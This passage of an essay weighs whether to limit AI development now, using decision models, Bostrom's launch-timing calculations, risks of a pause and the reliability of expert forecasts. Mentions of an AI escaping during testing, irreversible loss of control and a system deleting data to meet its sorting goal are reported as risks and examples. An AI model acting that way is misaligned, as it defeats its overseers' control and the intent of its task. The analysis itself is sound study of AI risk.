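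The formula does not include the date of the catastrophe, so, as in Parfit's view, nearness has no weight in itself. The decision is the same for a catastrophe in two years and one in thirty if the other quantities are the same. Those quantities may well differ in practice, because thirty years might bring better ways to restrict the technology or might let it spread until no restriction works. Which of these is more likely for AI is an empirical question.

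### When the warning may not come

Real warnings sometimes fail. Let *m* be the probability that no warning comes although the danger is real. A government that waits will then do nothing and suffer the whole loss. Acting now is better when

*c*(1 − *p*) < *pL*(*e*₁ − *e*₂) + *pm*(*e*₂*L* − *c*).

The new term is the protection the government loses when the warning fails, minus the cost it saves by not acting. If effectiveness stays at 80% and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, acting now is better only if the warning would fail more than 60% of the time. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, that threshold falls to about 7%.

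| Chance that the danger is real | Fall in effectiveness that favours acting now, if warnings never fail | Failure rate that favours acting now, if effectiveness stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 45 points | more than 60% |
| 50% | more than 5 points | more than about 7% |
| 90% | more than about 0.6 points | more than about 0.7% |

The two problems can also add up. Suppose the danger is 10% likely, effectiveness would fall from 80% to 60%, and the warning would fail half the time. Neither problem alone would justify acting now, but together they narrowly do, because the expected loss is 7 from acting now and 7.25 from waiting.

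The model leaves out false alarms, which make waiting less attractive. If one harmless case in five sets off the alarm, a government that waits will sometimes impose a needless restriction anyway, and the 45 points in the table fall to 36.

It also assumes that a restriction costs the same whenever it starts, although a longer restriction usually costs more. Suppose a restriction costs 1 a year and must last until year 15, when engineers will have a safe alternative. Starting now costs 15, and starting in year 10 costs 5. Even if the danger is 90% likely, acting now is then better only if waiting would reduce the restriction's effectiveness by about 12 points, rather than 0.6. The distance of a harm can therefore matter, because starting early may mean bearing the restriction for longer.

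Lost benefits also belong in *c*. If a restriction would delay important medicines, *c* might be 40 instead of 5. Acting now against a 10% danger would then be unjustified however much effectiveness would fall by waiting, because *c* would be four times the expected loss from doing nothing. A large enough *L* has the opposite effect. If *L* is 100,000 and *c* is 5, a danger with one chance in a thousand of being real justifies acting now as soon as waiting would reduce effectiveness by 5 points. Expected deaths raised the same difficulty for Echoa, and the model does not remove it.

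### Choices that nobody can undo

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness when people will later learn more about its value. Suppose that logging an old forest would bring in 60, and that the forest is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing if left standing. Its average value if left standing is 50, so an owner who expected to learn nothing more would log it. But if botanists will know its value in ten years, the owner can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 100 and log it if it is worth nothing. Waiting brings 80 on average, so it is better than logging now unless the delay costs more than 20. Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value for the extra value that preserving the forest has because of the chance to learn.

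Supporters of early limits can compare logging the forest to building an AI system that nobody could recall. A government can lift a limit on training if the danger proves imaginary, but nobody can reverse an extinction. The argument is good as far as it goes, but it favours whichever option is easier to reverse, and limits aren't perfectly reversible either. If they delay a cure, the deaths in the meantime can't be undone, and a temporary ban may become permanent. The two-date model includes an irreversible loss on each side. The government can't undo the harm of a needless restriction, which favours waiting, or regain the effectiveness that a restriction loses through delay, which favours acting.

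Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly society should adopt a technology such as generative AI if it can learn about the harms over time. In their model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that grows faster should be adopted more slowly. A more powerful technology would do more damage if it went wrong, so there is more reason to learn about it before relying on it. The published version (2024) limits this result to damage that is large as well as proportional.

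Unregulated companies adopt a technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it causes. A rule that treats every industry alike helps but generally does not fully correct this. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the economists who modeled this tentatively favor slower deployment, perhaps through a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular industries. Their model concerns how widely people use a technology, so it supports a gradual rollout more directly than a cap on training. Someone could accept a slow rollout and still want developers to build the technology quickly.

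### Bostrom's calculation

This is roughly what Bostrom recommends. His surgery analogy rests on a calculation of how long existing people should wait for superintelligence to become safer. He calls this focus on existing people a person-affecting view, as opposed to an impersonal view, which also counts future generations.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country, around 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years with a launch and 40 without one. Launching gives a longer life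 expectancy whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would extend life by only 20 years, the same reasoning gives a maximum acceptable risk of 33%, or 67% if life would also become twice as good. Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing, so a reader who doubts it has reason not to treat the 97% as a finding about AI.

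Bostrom then replaces the choice between now and never with a choice of date. Each year of safety work makes the launch less dangerous, but about 2.5% of people die in the meantime. Let *R* be the risk of a launch today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *d*₀ and *d*₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that gives existing people the longest life expectancy is

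*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*R*(*d*₀ + *r*)/(*d*₀ − *d*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. For a launch risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, this gives 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Some of Bostrom's other results are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
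| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

As in the two-date model, the timing depends on more than the size of the danger. At a risk of 50%, launching at once is best for existing people if safety work removes 1% of the risk each year, because too many of them would die before the work made much difference. If safety work removes 90% a year, they should wait less than two years, because the work is soon done. The best waits are longest when the rate of safety progress is between these extremes, or when the initial risk is very high. If safety work achieves nothing, launching immediately is best in the model even at a 95% risk, but at 99% it is best never to launch.

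The exact waits depend heavily on the assumptions, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait in the table is zero. If people care 3% less about each successive year, it becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it returns to zero. If extra years matter less to people who already have many, it becomes 4.4 years.

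Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed model, in which safety work goes fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away. Safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for the next year, before slowing again. If the risk starts at 50%, developers should pause for 1.3 years between building AGI and launching it. If they could also speed up its arrival, they should build it immediately and launch it after the same pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk instead starts at 80%, developers have no reason to hurry AGI's arrival, and they should pause for 2.2 years before launching it.

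Bostrom's advice on when to pause counts against limiting frontier training now only if developers can safely study AGI before they launch it. In his model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. He accepts that there may be no single moment of launch and expects the reasoning to apply to a gradual process too. But it applies poorly if a system could escape or do great harm during testing, because the last chance to act effectively would come before the pause he recommends.

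He also adds safety tests, which more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% but lengthens the average wait by about a year and a half. The tests in the model usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so even a government that used them well would accept considerable danger.

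### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom does not think his models support any particular policy, partly because a badly handled pause could do more harm than good. He lists fourteen ways this might happen.

A pause could be less effective than its supporters hope. It might produce paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the real risks. Development might move underground or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might push AI into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps worse safety work. States that signed an international agreement might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ended.

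Other items would make it harder to act later. If a pause came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they needed it. If nobody heeded a call for a pause and nothing terrible happened, the people who made it would lose credibility. AI companies might unite against the campaign and sideline safety researchers. Campaigners might become extreme or violent, and attitudes to AI might become so polarised that governments could no longer pass careful safety rules. In the two-date model, a premature attempt to restrict AI could lower *e*₂.

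The remaining items are harms in their own right. Campaigning for a pause might draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race. A pause might cause a recession and make people see the world as a struggle over limited resources. It would prolong exposure to dangers that better AI could have reduced, including some from existing AI. Enforcing it might require a powerful system of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism. A short pause might also become a permanent ban.

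A commenter on the Bostrom paper's online version answered that many of these worries describe a pause that failed, not one that worked. That is true, but a government has to choose before it knows whether its pause will work, so it must consider the chance of failure. The commenter has a better reply to the worry about totalitarianism, which is that states already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global tyranny. The commenter thinks large data centres would currently be no harder to control.

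The dangers of pausing also depend on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause by a leading developer that uses its head start for safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But the head start may be too short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that must begin before the risk passes a fixed ceiling and finish within the lead. In one scenario, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of learning to keep the risk below the ceiling afterwards, and the lead allows only 12 months. Bostrom accepts that if American and Chinese projects were nearly level as dangerous systems approached, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors to check. This is much closer to what supporters of limits want than his slogan suggests.

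### Replies to Bostrom

Most published replies criticise the calculation for what it leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that it measures only the length and quality of people's lives, although people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also thinks that concern for children, which favours waiting, is balanced by concern for ageing parents, which favours haste. These concerns may roughly balance within families, but that does not account for people's wish that humanity should continue.

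Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Habryka did not dispute this, but said that caring less about future people is different from not caring whether humanity dies out once everyone now alive has had a happy life. He seems right that very few people hold the second attitude, and the paper's calculation depends on something close to it.

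Another commenter compared two launches. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. The second is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Bostrom's simplest model values the two equally, yet almost everyone would be horrified by the second. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. This answers the charge that he endorses the second launch, but it also means that the 97% figure can't be used to show that anyone should accept such a risk.

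Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he would not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. The surgery analogy is weak on this point because a patient may accept a dangerous operation for himself, but a company that launches superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would rather live out the 40 years they have left.

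Another objection is that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. In his models, if a medical breakthrough cut death rates to the level he assumes after AGI, and did so as soon as AGI existed but before anyone launched it, the best pauses would lengthen, in some cases by decades. A government that expected such a breakthrough would have much less reason to hurry.

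### Counting future generations

Existing people lose a great deal by waiting, since about 170,000 of them die every day. Someone who cares mainly about future generations should count only the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses its prospects during the wait. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made such a disaster less likely.

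*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 post by Binder, compares the danger of launching AGI with the danger that something else destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is roughly when another year of safety work would remove only as much risk as waiting would add. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers have a 0.2% chance of ending humanity each year, and that the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Developers would then give humanity the best chance of survival by waiting about 31 years, until the risk from AI is just under 2%. With the same risk from AI, the best wait in Bostrom's model is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of about 19%.

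Even on this view, the optimal level of remaining risk is above zero. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. The 31-year wait also depends on safety work continuing to succeed throughout, and on the wait not becoming a permanent ban, which would deprive future generations of the benefits of superintelligence too.

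Waiting longer can be better even if future people count for much less than people alive today. One commenter on Bostrom's paper called counting them fully a ghastly moral stance, because they are so numerous that everyone now alive would hardly matter. Another commenter reran Bostrom's simple timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. On the model's assumptions, the longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and people could still expect to live about a thousand years.

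## How far can a distant catastrophe be predicted?

All these calculations start with someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Some critics object that nobody can be confident about an event many years away without assuming determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature determine everything that will happen. They argue that if people are free to change course, the future is open and nobody can know it.

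This objection rests on confusing a fixed future with a predictable one. Today's atmosphere may already determine whether it rains in Paris a year from now, but no meteorologist can forecast it, because errors too small to measure grow until the forecast is worthless. As far as physicists can tell, nothing determines when a particular atom of caesium-137 will decay, yet they are confident that about half the atoms in a sample will decay within thirty years. Human conduct can be predictable in a similar way: insurers forecast the number of crashes next year fairly well, even though every driver is free to drive carefully.

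Supporters of limits on AI development need to forecast only what will happen without those limits. Such a forecast doesn't assume that the future is fixed, since governments remain free to adopt limits. If a catastrophe were bound to happen whatever anyone did, limits would be pointless. The main difficulty is whether anyone has good enough evidence to make such a forecast many years ahead.

### How confidence fades with distance

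In Vergara's ten-year case, Echoa is 95% sure that Echor will attack. Suppose Echor is now on course to attack, but each year a coup, a treaty or a new enemy elsewhere might permanently divert it. For the probability of attack to be 95% after ten years, the chance of a diversion can be only about 0.5% a year, because 0.995¹⁰ is about 0.95. If the chance is 5% a year, the probability of attack falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Few governments know their neighbours' politics well enough to tell a 0.5% chance from a 5% one.

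Confidence in a prediction should also fall with the number of steps it requires, even if each step is very likely. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires five things: developers build a system far more capable than people, it has aims they did not intend, nobody notices in time, it gains enough access to do great harm, and nobody manages to stop it. If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

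In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He stresses that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step toward catastrophe spans several orders of magnitude, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also make a danger look smaller than it is, because the result covers only one route to disaster. If there were two independent routes, each with a probability of 59%, the chance that at least one led to disaster would be about 83%. A pessimist can use the same method to make a good outcome look unlikely. If the outcome needs five things to go right, and each is 90% likely, its probability is only 59%. Before multiplying, a forecaster has to show that the outcome requires every step.

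Some dangers are more likely to cause a catastrophe over a longer period. If the chance is a steady 2% each year, it adds up to 64% over fifty years, although no single year looks alarming. If the yearly chance halved every ten years, as it might if safety measures improved, the total would be only about 32%. So it is harder to claim that a particular course of events will end in disaster when the disaster is distant, but a recurring danger has more chances to cause one over a longer period.

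A recurring danger can be real even if confident predictions about it fail. In 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist and former physicist, told American scientists that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years if the arms race continued. None did, except in tests. Snow was wrong to be certain, but even if the chance of an explosion had been 2% a year, there would have been an 82% chance of none in ten years.

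### A war that planners thought inevitable

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. German planners feared that Russia would be too strong to defeat once it finished rearming in about 1917. In the spring of 1914 Moltke urged the foreign minister to bring about a war while Germany could still win it.

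The war that Moltke expected came that August, but his belief probably helped to cause it, because a government that thinks a war is inevitable has less reason to avoid it. To justify striking early, Germany needed a forecast that its rivals would attack later if it held back. Nobody can check that forecast, because Germany did not hold back. The great powers had got through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, and over the Balkans in 1908 and 1912, without a general war, which gives some reason to doubt the forecast.

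Acting early to prevent a predicted catastrophe removes some of the evidence that would have tested the prediction. If governments limited AI training and no catastrophe followed, supporters would credit the limits and opponents would say there had never been a danger. It would therefore help if both sides said in advance what they expect to happen along the way.

### Lazar's horizon

Critics of AI forecasts often object to a narrower kind of determinism. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar criticizes technological determinism, the belief that one can reliably predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties alone. He finds it in much of the theory of existential risk from AI. Some proponents think they can predict, without knowing anything about the world it would enter, that superintelligent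 AI would end human life unless researchers first made some profound discovery. Lazar compares this with earlier predictions that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers and that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions by itself.

A defender of the extinction forecast could reply that society matters less when a technology is powerful enough, just as who sits on a village council hardly affects whether a flood destroys the village. But this reply assumes that the AI system would be as hard to resist as a flood, which is part of what the defender has to show.

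Lazar thinks that looking ahead, rather than waiting for harm to appear, makes most sense when a technology is advancing quickly, can spread soon after it is invented, might turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. He thinks AI meets these conditions, though he notes that the second, rapid spread, is contentious. He also gives an example of early warnings that worked, saying that machine-learning systems that help to make decisions have discriminated against minorities less than the research literature gave reason to fear, partly because researchers exposed the problem early and proposed remedies.

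He makes conditional predictions rather than predicting how everything will turn out. He asks what hazards and opportunities plausible extensions of today's systems would create, given today's institutions. For example, if companies release AI agents into an economy dominated by a few large platforms, the agents will tend to concentrate power further. He presents this as one of many tendencies, and as one that designers and governments can counteract.

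Such projections are reliable only within what Lazar calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that we can reasonably understand from what we know about present AI and society. We are unlikely to learn which specific actions to take by speculating beyond the horizon, and gathering better evidence is usually wiser. Lazar suspects that AI able to transform every sector of society lies within the horizon. He sees a non-trivial chance of it within a decade, and expects that today's leading companies would build it, that it would resemble today's systems, and that society would still be broadly similar when it arrived.

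The resemblance is the most doubtful of these assumptions. It might not last if AI systems took over designing their successors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss that possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Even if Lazar is right about the horizon, his method identifies hazards without estimating the overall probability of catastrophe. It could support tests for deception or for dangerous knowledge of biology, but it cannot establish the high probability that the argument for limits starts from.

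### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody else can supply it either. They accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise but object when governments use them to restrict people, because they hold that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

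A forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by working from a theory. No AI has ever caused an extinction, though, and neither the extinction of animals nor the industrial revolution shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can use physics to extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

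That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars) tried to persuade one another about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The 75th-percentile AI expert's estimate was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile superforecaster's.

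Forecasters' track records don't show whose estimates of very small risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. An observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing the first score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore report one-in-a-million dangers as 1% dangers throughout a career without anyone noticing.

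The thought experiment is convincing about the difference between 1% and one in a million. It has less bearing on a dispute between 10% and 50%, because a forecaster who regularly made errors that large would soon have a visibly poor record on ordinary questions. The obstacle to settling that dispute is how little ordinary questions resemble human extinction.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) replies that the principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate much existing law. Governments already regulate to limit climate change and pandemics, although nobody can calculate those risks exactly. Tokson thinks a non-trivial chance of catastrophe is enough to justify precautions, and he would choose among policies by comparing their worst possible outcomes.

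He also argues that experts have some basis for their estimates. He divides the path to extinction into three steps: people develop an AI more capable than themselves, they fail to align its aims with human interests, and humanity, having lost its dominance, dies out. Each step has partial precedents. AI systems already surpass people at chess and many other tasks. One system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data because that was quickest. Since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities.

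Tokson is right that governments need not wait for exact figures, but the precedents barely limit the estimates. Probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50% for the three parts give a 20% risk of extinction, while 50%, 10% and 10% give 0.5%, and someone could cite the chess programs, the deleted data and the extinct species in support of either set. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave extinction or its equivalent a probability of at least 10%. In the latest AI Impacts survey when he wrote, that share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.

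Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in the other direction when they write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. As a reader pointed out in the comments, people who think the risk is impossible to estimate can hardly be confident about how a policy would change it. Narayanan and Kapoor give better advice when they recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The same reader would also require that the policies help if the risk is high. Reporting requirements and safety tests might meet both conditions, but a halt to frontier training is very unlikely to do more good than harm if the risk is negligible.

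Asking for a single number may be part of the trouble. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one. Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into a part for catastrophe, a part against it, and a part left unassigned because they don't know.

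An expert who gives a 25% probability of extinction might assign 25% of her belief to extinction and 75% to survival, leaving none unassigned. Another might assign 0.1% to extinction and 0.3% to survival, leaving 99.6% unassigned for lack of evidence, which also gives 25% if one counts only the assigned part. New evidence would probably not change the first expert's estimate much, but it could change the second's to almost any value, so a government deciding whether to wait has more to gain from doing research first if it relies on the second expert.

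### What people now estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business press article, describes the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

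These figures cover more than extinction, and the general question doesn't specify a time frame. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled. Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should advance. Over the next five years, 34% wanted faster global progress, 34% wanted slower progress, and 29% preferred the current pace.

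Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how an earlier round of the survey framed its question. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underestimate how robust it is. Wording and sampling can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard that asked almost the same question, but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend, and some from the two years between the surveys, but the extra word may also have led people to imagine a world without restrictions.

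The usual survey question has a serious limitation: it does not state what governments will do. Suppose one respondent thinks the risk is 30% without limits on AI development and 2% with them, and thinks governments have a 70% chance of adopting them. Her overall estimate is about 10%. Another thinks the risk is 10% whatever governments do. Both would answer 10%, although the first has a strong reason to support limits and the second has none.

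Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay was too pessimistic in concluding that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless. The reader doubted that anyone could describe a future without safety measures clearly enough to forecast it, since AI companies work on control for commercial reasons, to make their products do as customers ask. But a forecaster can compare two definite policies, such as present law with and without a cap on training, although hardly any published figures come from such a comparison.

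Individual researchers have given higher numbers. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he claims no precision for the figure but thinks that the fundamental disagreements won't be resolved until it is too late, and that the time to pause is now. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

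Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that month that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In December 2024 he had spoken of a 10% to 20% chance within thirty years. If the danger were the same each year, the earlier estimate would imply a yearly chance of 0.35% to 0.74%, and the later one about 1%. The later estimate is therefore more alarming, even though its percentage is no higher.

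Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a much higher estimate of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares his estimate with Irving's and Hubinger's and notes that the estimates rest on different assumptions. An argument for limits needs forecasts both with and without a slowdown, and Williams gave only the one without.

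The following table converts the dated estimates into yearly chances, on the simplifying assumption that the danger is the same every year.

| Who | Estimate | Period | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, if there is no regulation or slowdown | 70% | three years | about 33% |
| Hubinger | above 10% | ten years | above 1% |
| Hinton | 10% | ten years | about 1% |
| Median AI expert, 2022 tournament | 3% | to 2100 | about 0.04% |
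| Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | to 2100 | about 0.005% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than six thousand. Some of this difference comes from the condition Williams attached and from the years between the estimates. The table omits Irving's 50% because he didn't specify a period. It would mean about 7% a year if he meant ten years, but 1.4% if he meant fifty.

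The people who speak publicly are also not a random sample. In interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, Irving compared the odds to a coin toss and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety team members are over-represented.

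Agreement among forecasters can also mislead when they rely on the same sources. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and their answers clustered around 10%. The models probably repeat what they learned from published polls, so their answers are not 241 independent pieces of evidence. Human experts who read the same polls and work in the same circles may have the same problem to a lesser degree, just as several governments made the same mistake about Iraq's weapons.

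Experts agree more when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a probability above 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and such a loss would be far from extinction. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used a higher threshold, an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr published in Greek, drew on the institute's surveys to conclude that AI will probably not kill us all but that the odds are worryingly high.

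### How distant is the danger?

People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about whether it is distant. Most surveys ask when AI will reach some very high level of ability, rather than when a catastrophe would happen. The answers indicate at best when the gravest dangers might begin.

In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In the 2016 survey, that date was 2061. But when the latest survey asked a similar question about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, which is 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, puts the gap between the two answers at more than 69 years in the 2023 survey. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain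 the gap.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a demanding definition that covers nearly all mainly non-physical work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

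Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, expect it much sooner. In July 2026 their median date was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Easier definitions explain part of the difference. An older Metaculus forecast gave human–machine parity a 96% chance before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate-level exams.

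Others think the danger may be very close. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in which AI systems build better AI systems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

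A critic who tells Christiano that a distant danger doesn't justify restrictions disagrees with him about how near the danger is, before any question of ethics arises. If Christiano is right, even someone who insists on imminence might accept some limits now. But if 2027 and 2028 pass without incident, supporters who relied on the near date will have a weaker argument, while the argument of those who expect the danger by 2050 will barely change.

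### How good have the forecasts been?

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent results on standard tests of AI ability suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

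Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in passing that anyone who trusts extinction estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters have generally done better than specialists. The Olympiad question weakens that suggestion, since both groups did badly on it and the superforecasters did worse. One question cannot show which group is better overall, but it is a reason not to defer automatically to the lower estimate.

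Some forecasters have erred in the other direction by expecting progress too soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research in 2027, with human extinction in one of its two endings. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, progress on the measurable ones was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the others were on schedule. At that pace, an event predicted to be two years away would take about three. During 2025 the group moved its expected dates further into the future, but the November 2026 update returned them to 2027.

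Forecasters on Metaculus have also moved their dates. According to 80,000 Hours, they thought in 2020 that general AI was about fifty years away, but by the end of 2024 they expected it around 2031. By July 2026 the date was October 2032, still about six years away after more than a year and a half. Good forecasters revise their dates when they learn something, so these changes are not necessarily a sign of bad forecasting. But a government that had planned its restrictions around the 2020 forecast would have had to rewrite the plan, and dates that move by decades within a few years will probably move again.

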